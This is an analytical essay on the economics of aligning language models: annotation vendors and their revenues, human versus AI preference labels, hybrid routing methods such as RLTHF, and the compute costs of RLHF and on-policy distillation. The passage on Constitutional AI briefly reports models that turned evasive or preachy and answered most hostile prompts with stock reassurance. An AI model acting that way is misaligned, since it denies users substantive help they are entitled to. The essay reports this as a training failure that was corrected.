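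Revenue has kept growing. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor was taking in $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026, up from $2 billion in June. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, a former job site for graduates, was taking in nearly $1 billion a year. Hovde (2025) wrote in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading laboratory spent roughly $1 billion a year on annotation.

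Chinese laboratories also buy from American vendors. Forbes published the usual estimate of their spending, $500 million a year for the six largest. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, repeats it as "over $500 million" while arguing for a ban on such sales. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs told Forbes that executives at Tencent and ByteDance had given them the estimate. The figure is therefore third-hand, though it comes from people who might know.

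It also seems inconsistent with an estimate from inside China. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts China's whole budget for core high-end data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. The two estimates may cover different kinds of data, or one of them may be wrong. Mercor expects more Chinese business. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for customers among Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

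The same Huxiu article gives a reason to doubt that buyers always get the human judgement they pay for. It describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the people at the bottom earned 1.5 to 3 yuan an item (about 22 to 44 cents). They labelled the first 5% carefully, for the buyer's checks, and padded out the other 95%. Buyers now train models with and without a vendor's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist vendors whose data doesn't. Interconnects had warned earlier that buyers can hardly be sure a vendor's workers didn't use a language model. A team that pays for human feedback therefore has to budget for checking it as well.

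### How much of this money pays for alignment

None of these revenue figures separates alignment from other work, and much of the spending now appears to go on professional skills. *Feeding the machine* calls preference data a "crude signal". A click on the better of two answers doesn't indicate what was wrong with the worse one, so laboratories have turned to experts who explain in detail what good work looks like.

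The writer in 凤凰网's account, who used the pseudonym Katya, did both kinds of work. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and each task took hours. A model can then use these criteria to grade any number of further answers, so developers pay for the expert's judgement only once. On her second project, she rated real conversations for whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone, which is closer to alignment in the sense of *A General Language Assistant*.

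Laboratories also buy simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the result. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Dagher cites a price of about $300,000 for a convincing copy of an office chat program, and says that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones. In research group Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. This spending is mainly on capability. It may teach a model to book a table or reconcile accounts, but it does little to teach the model when to refuse.

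The cost of expert time adds up quickly. According to Dagher, Mercor had 256 professionals, with an average of almost 13 years' experience, each spend five to ten days building simulated firms for one set of evaluation tasks. At eight hours a day and $90 to $150 an hour, their wages alone would come to between $0.9 million and $3.1 million.

Vendors make the strongest claims for this work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that no model inherently knows how professionals do a task or how a particular company wants it done. Foody was announcing a $750 million investment in Mercor and profits if customers believe this. EconoTimes reports Mercor's own test of the claim. After training on 1,928 tasks that specialists had prepared, Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model, solved 27% of 480 other tasks at the first attempt, up from 16%. The gain is large, but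 it is in skill at professional work, and the test doesn't show whether tasks written by a model would have worked as well.

The vendors also use a lot of AI. Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody. Contractors' pay is separate and probably larger. So some of the human data a laboratory buys is already produced by people and AI together.

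These totals are therefore a poor guide to what a team would pay just to align a model. Half a million dollars for preference labels is a better starting estimate than the $1 billion a year that a leading laboratory spends on all kinds of annotation.

### Does labelling cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, tried to compare labelling and computing costs directly. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of large labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and the reported computing costs of training six leading models from that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

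The two sums cover different things. The revenues come from all the vendors' customers, for every purpose, and Scale AI, for example, also runs a subsidiary that labels images. The computing costs cover only the final training runs of six models, though the vendors served many more, and they leave out experiments, failed runs and hardware. If the developers' experiments and failed runs cost more than 2.1 times as much as the final runs, total computing costs exceeded the vendors' revenues even by Zhu and Kang's figures.

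Zhu and Kang's growth figures need even more care. They report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing grew by a factor of 1.3. Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024, and Surge reportedly over $1 billion. If the total had grown 88-fold, the industry would have earned not much more than $20 million in 2023, which is hard to believe. The 88 looks more like an average of separate companies' growth rates. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor, which started from almost nothing, accounts for most of the reported growth, and they don't expect such growth to last.

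Two case studies support the same conclusion, though both involve tasks with checkable answers rather than alignment. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and cost about $500,000 in computing. At an assumed $100 per human label, labeling those examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took 600 examples and $360 of computing. At the same price per label, the labels would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

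Nobody reported paying these data bills. Zhu and Kang worked out what the examples would cost if people had labelled them, so the $100 decides the result. At Mercor's markup, $100 buys about 40 minutes from an expert on $100 an hour. That is reasonable for writing a hard problem and checking its solution, and far too much for saying which of two answers is more polite. The price at which labels and computing cost the same is easy to find:

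- MiniMax-M1: $500,000 ÷ 140,000 = $3.57 per label
- SkyRL-SQL: $360 ÷ 600 = $0.60 per label

Zhu and Kang note that data would still cost more than computing even if the price they used were ten times too high. This holds for both models at $10 a label. But at $1, the price of a cheap preference label, MiniMax-M1's data would cost $140,000, less than a third of the cost of computing.

A developer can also reuse a dataset across training runs but has to pay for computing each time. Five runs of MiniMax-M1's training would cost $2.5 million in computing, while the hypothetical data bill would stay at $14 million. Reuse saves less on preference labels, since they go out of date as the model changes.

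In Interconnects, Lambert suggests nearly the opposite, that human data may still be cheap compared with chips. The disagreement arises partly because Lambert counts the whole computing budget, including the original training of the base model, whereas Zhu and Kang count only final runs and, in the case studies, only the last stage of training. Zhu and Kang's comparison is more relevant to a small team that starts from a free base model, because its computing bill may be a few thousand dollars, far less than a $500,000 labelling contract. A laboratory that trains its own base model can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on labels and still spend more on computing.

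### Costs outside the invoice

Human feedback can harm the workers who provide it, because someone has to read harmful text to teach a model not to write it. Anthropic's first RLHF project asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for OpenAI, to train a filter for toxic text. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. The vendor, Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour, a price that did not account for this harm. Reducing this exposure is one of the better arguments, besides saving money, for letting a model label harmful text.

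Better-paid experts face a different risk. Laboratories can stop buying their work at short notice because contractors absorb the loss. Mercor required one worker, Katya, to install monitoring software and paused her first project two days after she started. A supervisor cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. In a Verge feature by Josh Dzieza, summarised by Longreads and based on dozens of interviews with such workers, a screenwriter calls the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". In California, workers are suing both Surge and Scale over unpaid wages and over being treated as contractors instead of employees.

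Buying human data also means trusting a vendor with confidential information. In March 2026 hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and video interviews with experts. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the stolen data was on offer for $1 million, less than the $1.5 million Mercor was paying its contractors every day. Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly for fear that the breach had exposed how it trains its models. It isn't clear how much training data the hackers got. But a laboratory that pays for exclusive human data to gain an advantage over its rivals can lose that advantage through a supplier's security failure, and the contract price doesn't include that risk.

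## The case for splitting the budget between people and models

Human labels are expensive and noisy, while AI labels are cheap but share the biases of the model that produces them. Some developers therefore have people label only the pairs of answers that models judge badly, and have models label the rest. A human label adds almost nothing when the model already agrees with people about a pair, so the money is better spent on pairs the model gets wrong. It is difficult to find those pairs without first paying people to label all of them.

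### Constitutional AI: a division by topic

Constitutional AI was the first large example of splitting the work between people and a model. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 135,296 comparisons labelled by people for helpfulness and 182,831 labelled by a model for harmlessness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

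For each harmlessness label, the judging model read a conversation, two answers marked A and B, and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" as the label. A label of 0.7 to 0.3 gives the reward model the judge's confidence as well as its choice, and this worked much better than recording only the winner. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it gave one answer a probability near 100% every time, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

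Written principles are also easier to correct than human labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers had earlier rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and models trained on their labels learned to evade. Fixing that with human labels means collecting new ones. Bai and colleagues, who used written principles, found that some of their models became preachy after too much training and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

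They divided the work by topic to show that a team could do without human labels for harmlessness. They had not found that the model was worse at judging helpfulness, and noted that they could have mixed both kinds of label for both topics. Two later methods instead assign each pair individually to a person or a model.

### Hybrid Preferences: predicting which pairs need a person

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for predicting the quality of a mixture of labels before training on it.

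1. The researchers collected more than 10,000 pairs of answers and had both crowdworkers and GPT-4 label them. They called this dataset MultiPref.
2. They made mixed versions of the dataset, in which some pairs had the human label and the rest had GPT-4's. They trained a reward model on each version and scored it on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.
3. They described each version by counting the pairs with certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers, that had gone to people. A quadratic regression then learned to predict the RewardBench score from these counts.
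4. They used the regression to predict scores for new mixtures, without training on them, and kept the best one.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human-labelled dataset. Miranda reports similar patterns on three older datasets (Helpsteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm).

Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple pairs don't need a person to label them and that the most complex ones may be just as hard for people as for models. If so, sending the hardest cases to ordinary labellers wastes money. The finding also casts some doubt on having a model produce all the harmlessness labels, as Constitutional AI did.

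The researchers used RewardBench both to choose their mixtures and to judge them, and it may be a poor guide to quality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on newer tests.

### RLTHF: sending likely errors to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the model's mistakes directly. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. Their method uses a reward model to find labels that don't fit the general pattern:

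1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair, following a description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, the reward model scores both answers, and the team subtracts the score of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. A large positive gap means that the label fits what the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A small or negative gap suggests an error or a hard case.
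4. The team sorts the pairs by this gap. It trusts the labels at the top. At the very bottom, the reward model disagrees so strongly that the team reverses the labels without asking anyone. People label pairs just above those.
5. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, with each human label repeated about four times so that the AI labels don't drown it out. It then returns to step 3.

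In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues ran this loop on a random quarter of the data, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People labeled 6% of the first set and 7% of the second, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 comparisons. On HH-RLHF, agreement with the reference labels rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with the method's. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

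Next they trained a small language model on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model or rollouts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each DPO model's answers with those of the same model after SFT alone. The table gives the share of comparisons that the DPO model won.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
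| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing carefully which pairs people label mattered more than adding human labels at random. With around 4,000 test prompts per dataset, RLTHF's lead over human labels is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but small. The method helped much more on HH-RLHF, where GPT-4o's labels alone gave no improvement over SFT, than on TL;DR, where they were nearly as good as human labels. A team with a model that labels its task well therefore has less to gain from sending selected pairs to people.

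The 6% figure is probably too optimistic. The experiments used existing "human" labels from the public datasets, which contain many mistakes. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the corrected labels as the truth throughout. The 9,700 labels had therefore been corrected with the help of the other 151,000. Labels bought from contractors would be much noisier, particularly on the difficult pairs that this method selects.

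### What a mixed dataset costs

If people label a share f of n pairs, the bill for labels is

**cost = n × [f × human price + (1 − f) × AI price]**

For 100,000 labels at $5 each from people and $0.01 each from a model, RLTHF's 6% gives

100,000 × [0.06 × $5 + 0.94 × $0.01] = $30,940.

| Human share | Where the share comes from | Cost of 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | AI labels only | $1,000 |
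| 6% | RLTHF on HH-RLHF | $30,940 |
| 7% | RLTHF on TL;DR | $35,930 |
| 37% | Hybrid Preferences on MultiPref | $185,630 |
| 43% | Constitutional AI | $215,570 |
| 100% | Human labels only | $500,000 |

At these prices, almost all the money in every mixture goes to people, so the total cost depends mainly on the human share. With an expensive model, the AI labels can cost more than the human ones, because RLTHF has the model label every pair first, including those that later go to people. GPT-6.2 Astra reasoning at length costs 53 cents a label, so the AI labels would cost $53,000 and the human ones $30,000.

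The formula leaves out several costs. Pairs that are hard for a model probably take people longer to label. If the 6,000 human labels cost $10 each instead of $5, the total rises from $30,940 to $60,940. Writing instructions and training labellers costs about the same for 6,000 labels as for 100,000, and vendors prefer large orders. RLTHF also takes time, because people have to wait for a new reward model between rounds. Xu and colleagues found little benefit from very small batches and recommend splitting the human labels into about two batches.

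### Does mixing help, and can a team start without human labels?

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from combining human and AI labels. For their summarisation task, they trained one reward model on both. Raters preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and raters liked the two models equally in a direct comparison.

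This experiment added AI labels to the full set of human ones. It suggests that extra AI labels are of little use to a team that already has plenty of human labels, but it doesn't test whether a few well-chosen human labels can replace a full set. Lee and colleagues also suggest collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training with AI feedback first and then collecting human preferences on the improved model's answers, but they tried neither.

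Liu and colleagues found a clear benefit from human work when they built a dataset of 26 million preference pairs. People carefully checked a small set of pairs. For each new pair, the pipeline added similar human-checked examples to the labelling models' prompts. In a test of one round, filtering the data with models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the models human-checked examples added 0.9 points to the gain from models alone. Those benchmarks include mathematics and coding as well as preferences, so the gains are not purely in alignment.

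Human labels helped much more when labellers had more information and better tools. Labellers who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they had notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 when they also had search engines and AI assistants. The human part of a budget may therefore be better spent on a few carefully researched labels than on many quick ones, even though each researched label costs more.

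The other objection is that a team needs human labels before it can decide where to use them. Hybrid Preferences required human labels on all 10,000 or so pairs in MultiPref, which would cost $50,000 at $5 each. If people label 37% of later pairs and a model labels the rest at $0.01 each, the average saving is $3.14 per pair (0.63 × ($5 − $0.01)), so a team would have to label about 16,000 more pairs to recover that cost. This assumes that the regression still works on the new data. RLTHF needs fewer human labels at the start, because people check under 0.1% of the pairs, all from the trusted region, to make sure the model has roughly understood the task.

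A team can also begin with a fixed budget for human review and improve the routing as labels arrive. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes such a system for labelling products in online shops. It sorts items into those a model can label at once, those that need longer reasoning and those that should go to a person. However, people disagree more about whether an answer is tactful than about product labels, which follow written rules.

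### Mixed data at NVIDIA

To train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA built a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring two answers. The reward model's training data combined human preferences from HelpSteer3, some of the roughly 140,000 human votes in a dataset from the Arena leaderboard, and machine-generated safety data. As in Constitutional AI, people supplied the general preferences and models supplied much of the safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data mixture and trained its reward model from the same Qwen3 model.

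NVIDIA uses people for some safety judgements. For *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a model that screens text and images for unsafe content, in-house annotators labelled model-written answers. Mistakes found in a second check went back to the annotators, and an audit covered a random 10% of the labels.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline with both human feedback and distillation stages. NVIDIA used RLHF to train a separate "alignment teacher", with a generative reward model as the judge and some newly collected preference data. It then used on-policy distillation to train the final Super model from that teacher and others for reasoning, vision and agent tasks. The alignment teacher graded 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second.

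NVIDIA also reduced the compute needed for judging. It penalised the reward model for long reasoning and compared every answer with one fixed answer from Gemma 4, an open Google model. Judging 16 answers to a prompt this way takes 16 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

Lambert sees a similar division across the field. Models now write most example answers, since few people can match them at scale, but leading laboratories still want preference data from people. Models also do much of the scoring in evaluations, while people create the tests and decide what counts as correct.

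### Grading criteria: people write them, models apply them

Mercor's contractors write grading criteria, often called rubrics, for models to apply. The principles in Constitutional AI are an early, very general version. A more specific rubric for a medical question might require an answer to name the warning signs, recommend seeing a doctor and avoid a diagnosis. The judge model scores each point separately, so the team can see why an answer scored badly.

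For the alignment teacher in Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA replaced a single overall score with the average of the scores on each rubric. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists human-defined rubrics among the filters for about 1.2 million examples of chip-design code, which is capability data.

The savings depend on how often a team reuses a rubric. Suppose an expert costs the buyer $150 an hour and spends two hours writing a rubric for a single prompt. If the model being trained writes 16 answers to that prompt, the $300 rubric costs almost $19 per answer, far more than an ordinary preference label. If it writes 1,000, the rubric costs 30 cents per answer. Unlike a preference label, a rubric can also be used on answers from later versions of the model, so a team can spread its cost over several training runs. General principles are cheaper still, because one set covers every prompt, but they leave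 more of the judgement to the model.

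## How much computing each approach needs

The computing needed to train a model depends mostly on the training method, whoever supplies the labels. Reinforcement learning takes far more computing than imitating finished answers, mainly because the model has to keep writing new answers while it learns. A newer form of distillation also trains the student on its own answers, but the student learns much more from each one. This method has beaten reinforcement learning in mathematics with a tenth of the GPU-hours, but there is much less evidence about how it compares for alignment.

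### Four models in memory at once

RLHF with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, keeps four models in memory: the main model, the reward model, the frozen copy used for the penalty, and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward an answer will earn, so that PPO can reinforce answers that do better than expected. PPO has to train both the main model and the critic.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) allows 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one. If all four models have N parameters, PPO needs

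18N + 18N + 2N + 2N = 40N bytes

or about 280 GB for models of 7 billion parameters. An A100 or H100 chip usually has 80 GB, so even a fairly small model needs at least four chips. SFT needs only 18N bytes, or 126 GB. DPO needs 140 GB, because it uses just the model in training and a frozen copy. So does GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. GRPO saves memory but has to generate more answers.

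The four models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues trained their 175-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. If the critic was also that small, the rule gives about 3,600 GB instead of 7,000. Models can also share weights. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) combined the reward model with the frozen copy, and the critic with the model in training. This freed memory for larger batches, which cut the time per example by up to 65%.

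Memory determines how many chips a team needs, and rollouts, the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning, largely determine how long the team needs them. The model has to write each rollout one token at a time, whereas in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a chip can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. Each batch also needs new rollouts, because the previous update changed the model.

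In *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) aligned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization, using one server with eight A100 GPUs. They didn't have enough computing power to generate new answers during training, and tools that speed up generation, for example by compressing the weights, were hard to use while the model's weights kept changing. Instead, they had the SFT model write 8 or 16 answers to each prompt beforehand, scored these with a reward model and trained on the fixed set.

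### What a run costs

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, and its supervised fine-tuning took 4.9. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, these come to about 3,600 and 290 GPU-hours. That much reinforcement learning was a large expense for a university group but a small one for OpenAI. It was worth the money, since Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

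Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) give the clearest early comparison of PPO with simpler methods in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be more helpful, using 100,000 samples and a reward model built on human preference labels. PPO took 730 A100-hours, while a method they call conditional alignment took 65, including data preparation.

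Conditional alignment uses a fixed set of answers. A reward model scores each answer, and the researchers include the score in the prompt, so the model learns what answers scoring 5.0 or −5.0 look like. When people use the trained model, the prompt always asks for an answer that scores 5.0. On 160 test prompts, GPT-4 gave this model an average of 7.06 out of 10, compared with 7.02 for the PPO model.

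Both methods used the same human labels, so the reduction in computing came entirely from dropping reinforcement learning. Training only on answers with above-average scores also needed little computing, at 27.5 hours, but the resulting model scored 6.05, below the 6.45 from SFT alone.

PPO probably didn't need the full 730 hours, even in 2023. Hu and colleagues spread an 8-billion-parameter model over 12 servers, using software meant for much larger models, and chips sat idle part of the time until others finished. They also didn't use several known ways to speed up generation.

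For a larger model, Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, estimates that an RLHF run with 70 billion parameters costs $9,600:

- 10,000 steps × 45 seconds = 125 hours
- 125 hours × 64 A100 chips = 8,000 GPU-hours
- 8,000 GPU-hours × $1.20 = $9,600

Generating the next answers while training on the previous ones would cut this to about $7,500. This is a worked example, not the bill for an actual run. The $1.20 is a spot price, which cloud providers charge for spare chips they can take back at short notice. At twice that price, the run would cost $19,200. The estimate excludes the cost of failed attempts, labels, reward model training and evaluation.

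Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has become much cheaper. *PocketRL* (2026) describes software that trains a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 100 steps on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, for $1.40. Each step covers 16 prompts with eight answers each, for a total of 12,800 answers. Training a 27-billion-parameter model takes four cards and costs $23.59. With the next cheapest programs, the same training costs $6.42 for the smaller model and $102.82 for the larger one.

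These runs are short, and they need no reward model because a program checks the answers. Still, they suggest that much of the earlier expense came from inefficient software. *PocketRL*'s figures imply a price of about $2.80 an hour for an H100, which the dollar conversions below use.

### How on-policy distillation works

In ordinary distillation, the student never sees its own mistakes during training, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. An early error can then take it further and further from anything it has practised on, especially in long answers. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher grade them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) sets out the procedure:

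1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer once and gives the probability that it would have assigned to each token, given the text before it.
3. A program compares the two models' probabilities for each token to get a grade.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with good grades more probable and tokens with bad grades less so.

The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. With p(k) for the student's probability of token k and q(k) for the teacher's, the loss at one position is

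reverse KL = Σ p(k) [ log p(k) − log q(k) ], summed over every token k in the vocabulary.

It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, doesn't compute the whole sum. It uses only the token that the student actually wrote:

grade = log q(token) − log p(token)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%. The grade is log(0.01 / 0.5), or about −3.9, a heavy penalty. If the teacher gives it 60% instead, the grade is about +0.2.

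The loss in ordinary distillation weights each token by the teacher's probability, which trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write. The reverse version weights each token by the student's probability instead, so the student can learn just one of the teacher's likely ways of answering. This suits a small student that can't reproduce the teacher's full range.

The grade is also the RLHF penalty with its sign reversed and the teacher in place of the frozen SFT model. A team with working RLHF code can therefore switch to on-policy distillation by replacing the SFT model with the teacher and removing the reward model.

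### Why a grade for every token helps

In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem gets one bad score. The score doesn't show which step was wrong, so the update discourages the good steps along with the bad ones, and the model needs many more attempts to learn which are which. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. Grades for each token carry more information as the answer gets longer, although many are close to zero and add little.

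In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the question is how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but a student model with 4 billion parameters treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher model gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

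Token grades also save time by letting the student train on shorter rollouts. The teacher can grade the first part of an answer without the rest, whereas a program can check a solution only when it is finished.

On-policy distillation isn't necessarily cheaper per token. With a student of 8 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, the rules of thumb for FLOPs give, for each token:

- Student writing: 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion
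- Teacher reading: 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion
- Student update: 6 × 8 billion = 48 billion

The total for distillation is 128 billion. The same count for RLHF, with a reward model of 8 billion parameters and no critic, is 96 billion. Distillation can therefore use less computing only if it needs fewer tokens.

### Qwen3's comparison

The most widely cited measurement is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher-written answers, then trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and coding prompts. AIME is an American mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

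| | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not reported | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% |

At $2.80 an hour, reinforcement learning would have cost about $50,000 and distillation about $5,000. Distillation also scored higher on every benchmark. Its 1,800 hours cover only the last stage and exclude the computing used to train the starting model and make the teacher.

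The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. Given 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the starting model and the reinforcement learning model both solved 90.0% at least once, and the distilled model solved 93.3%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is a single problem, as it is for AIME 2025. This is weak evidence, unlike the consistent lead in the table.

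### Where "9 times" and "30 times" come from

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the Qwen result and reported that on-policy distillation needs 9 to 30 times less computing than ordinary distillation on more teacher-written answers.

The company first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 answers from a public dataset, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared two ways of raising that score to 70%. The FLOPs for the first, training on more examples, are four times those of the initial training, so they appear to cover the additional 1.6 million examples needed to reach 2 million.

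| Way of getting from 60% to 70% | Teacher FLOPs | Student FLOPs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written answers | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.66 × 10²⁰ |

If somebody else has already published the answers, the team pays only for training the student on them:

1.5 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.66 × 10²⁰ ≈ 9

If the team also has to run the teacher to write them, the saving is larger:

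4.9 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.66 × 10²⁰ ≈ 30

Both ratios leave out the initial training that the two routes share, which took 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the student and 8.5 × 10²⁰ for the teacher. Including this training in both totals reduces the saving to about 3.4 times with free answers and 4.4 times without. A team that starts from a base model can expect savings of that size, because it also has to do the initial training.

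The baseline was also an extrapolation. Thinking Machines Lab extended the trend from the first 400,000 examples to estimate that the model would reach 70% at 2 million. If progress slowed along the way, ordinary distillation would need more computing than estimated, and the ratios would be too low. They could be too high if better examples reduced the number needed.

The company's table also lists reinforcement learning as needing about as much computing as the extrapolated baseline. The company bases this on Qwen's 17,920 GPU-hours and on assumptions about how efficiently supervised fine-tuning runs. But training the student on the extra examples would take only about 1,040 GPU-hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The two amounts match only if the chips run at about a seventeenth of that speed. Qwen's direct measurement is a better guide to how much computing reinforcement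 learning needs.

Thinking Machines Lab ran its experiments on Tinker, a model-training service it sells, so it benefits if more people adopt methods like this one. But it is fairly open about its assumptions. For example, it discloses that the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model, which worked slightly better, and that the table counts FLOPs for a 32-billion-parameter teacher to keep the comparison fair.

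### Somebody still has to run reinforcement learning

In another mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning and then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. Distillation took fewer than 10 steps to reach the level that reinforcement learning had reached in 70. It also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less computing overall.

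The teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights, so the teacher's only advantage was what it had learned from reinforcement learning. According to Thinking Machines Lab, reinforcement learning uses most of its computing on search, in which the model tries many small variations of its approach and keeps the ones that score well. Distillation skips the search and copies only the resulting approach.

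Distillation saves money only if a team wants more than one model, because the team must first pay for reinforcement learning on the model it distills from. If reinforcement learning costs $10,000 and each distillation costs a fiftieth of that, training five models separately costs $50,000, while training one and distilling it into four others costs $10,800. Alibaba did roughly this with Qwen3, putting only the largest models through the full four-stage training and distilling six smaller ones from them.

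Distillation also needs fewer prompts. In reinforcement learning, a model that sees the same problem repeatedly tends to memorise its answer. Thinking Machines Lab distilled a teacher into a student using a single mathematics problem, for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each, and the student came close to the teacher's AIME score. This matters for alignment because realistic prompts can be hard to collect, but nobody has shown that training on one conversation about a dangerous request would teach a model much about how to handle others.

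### Cheaper versions

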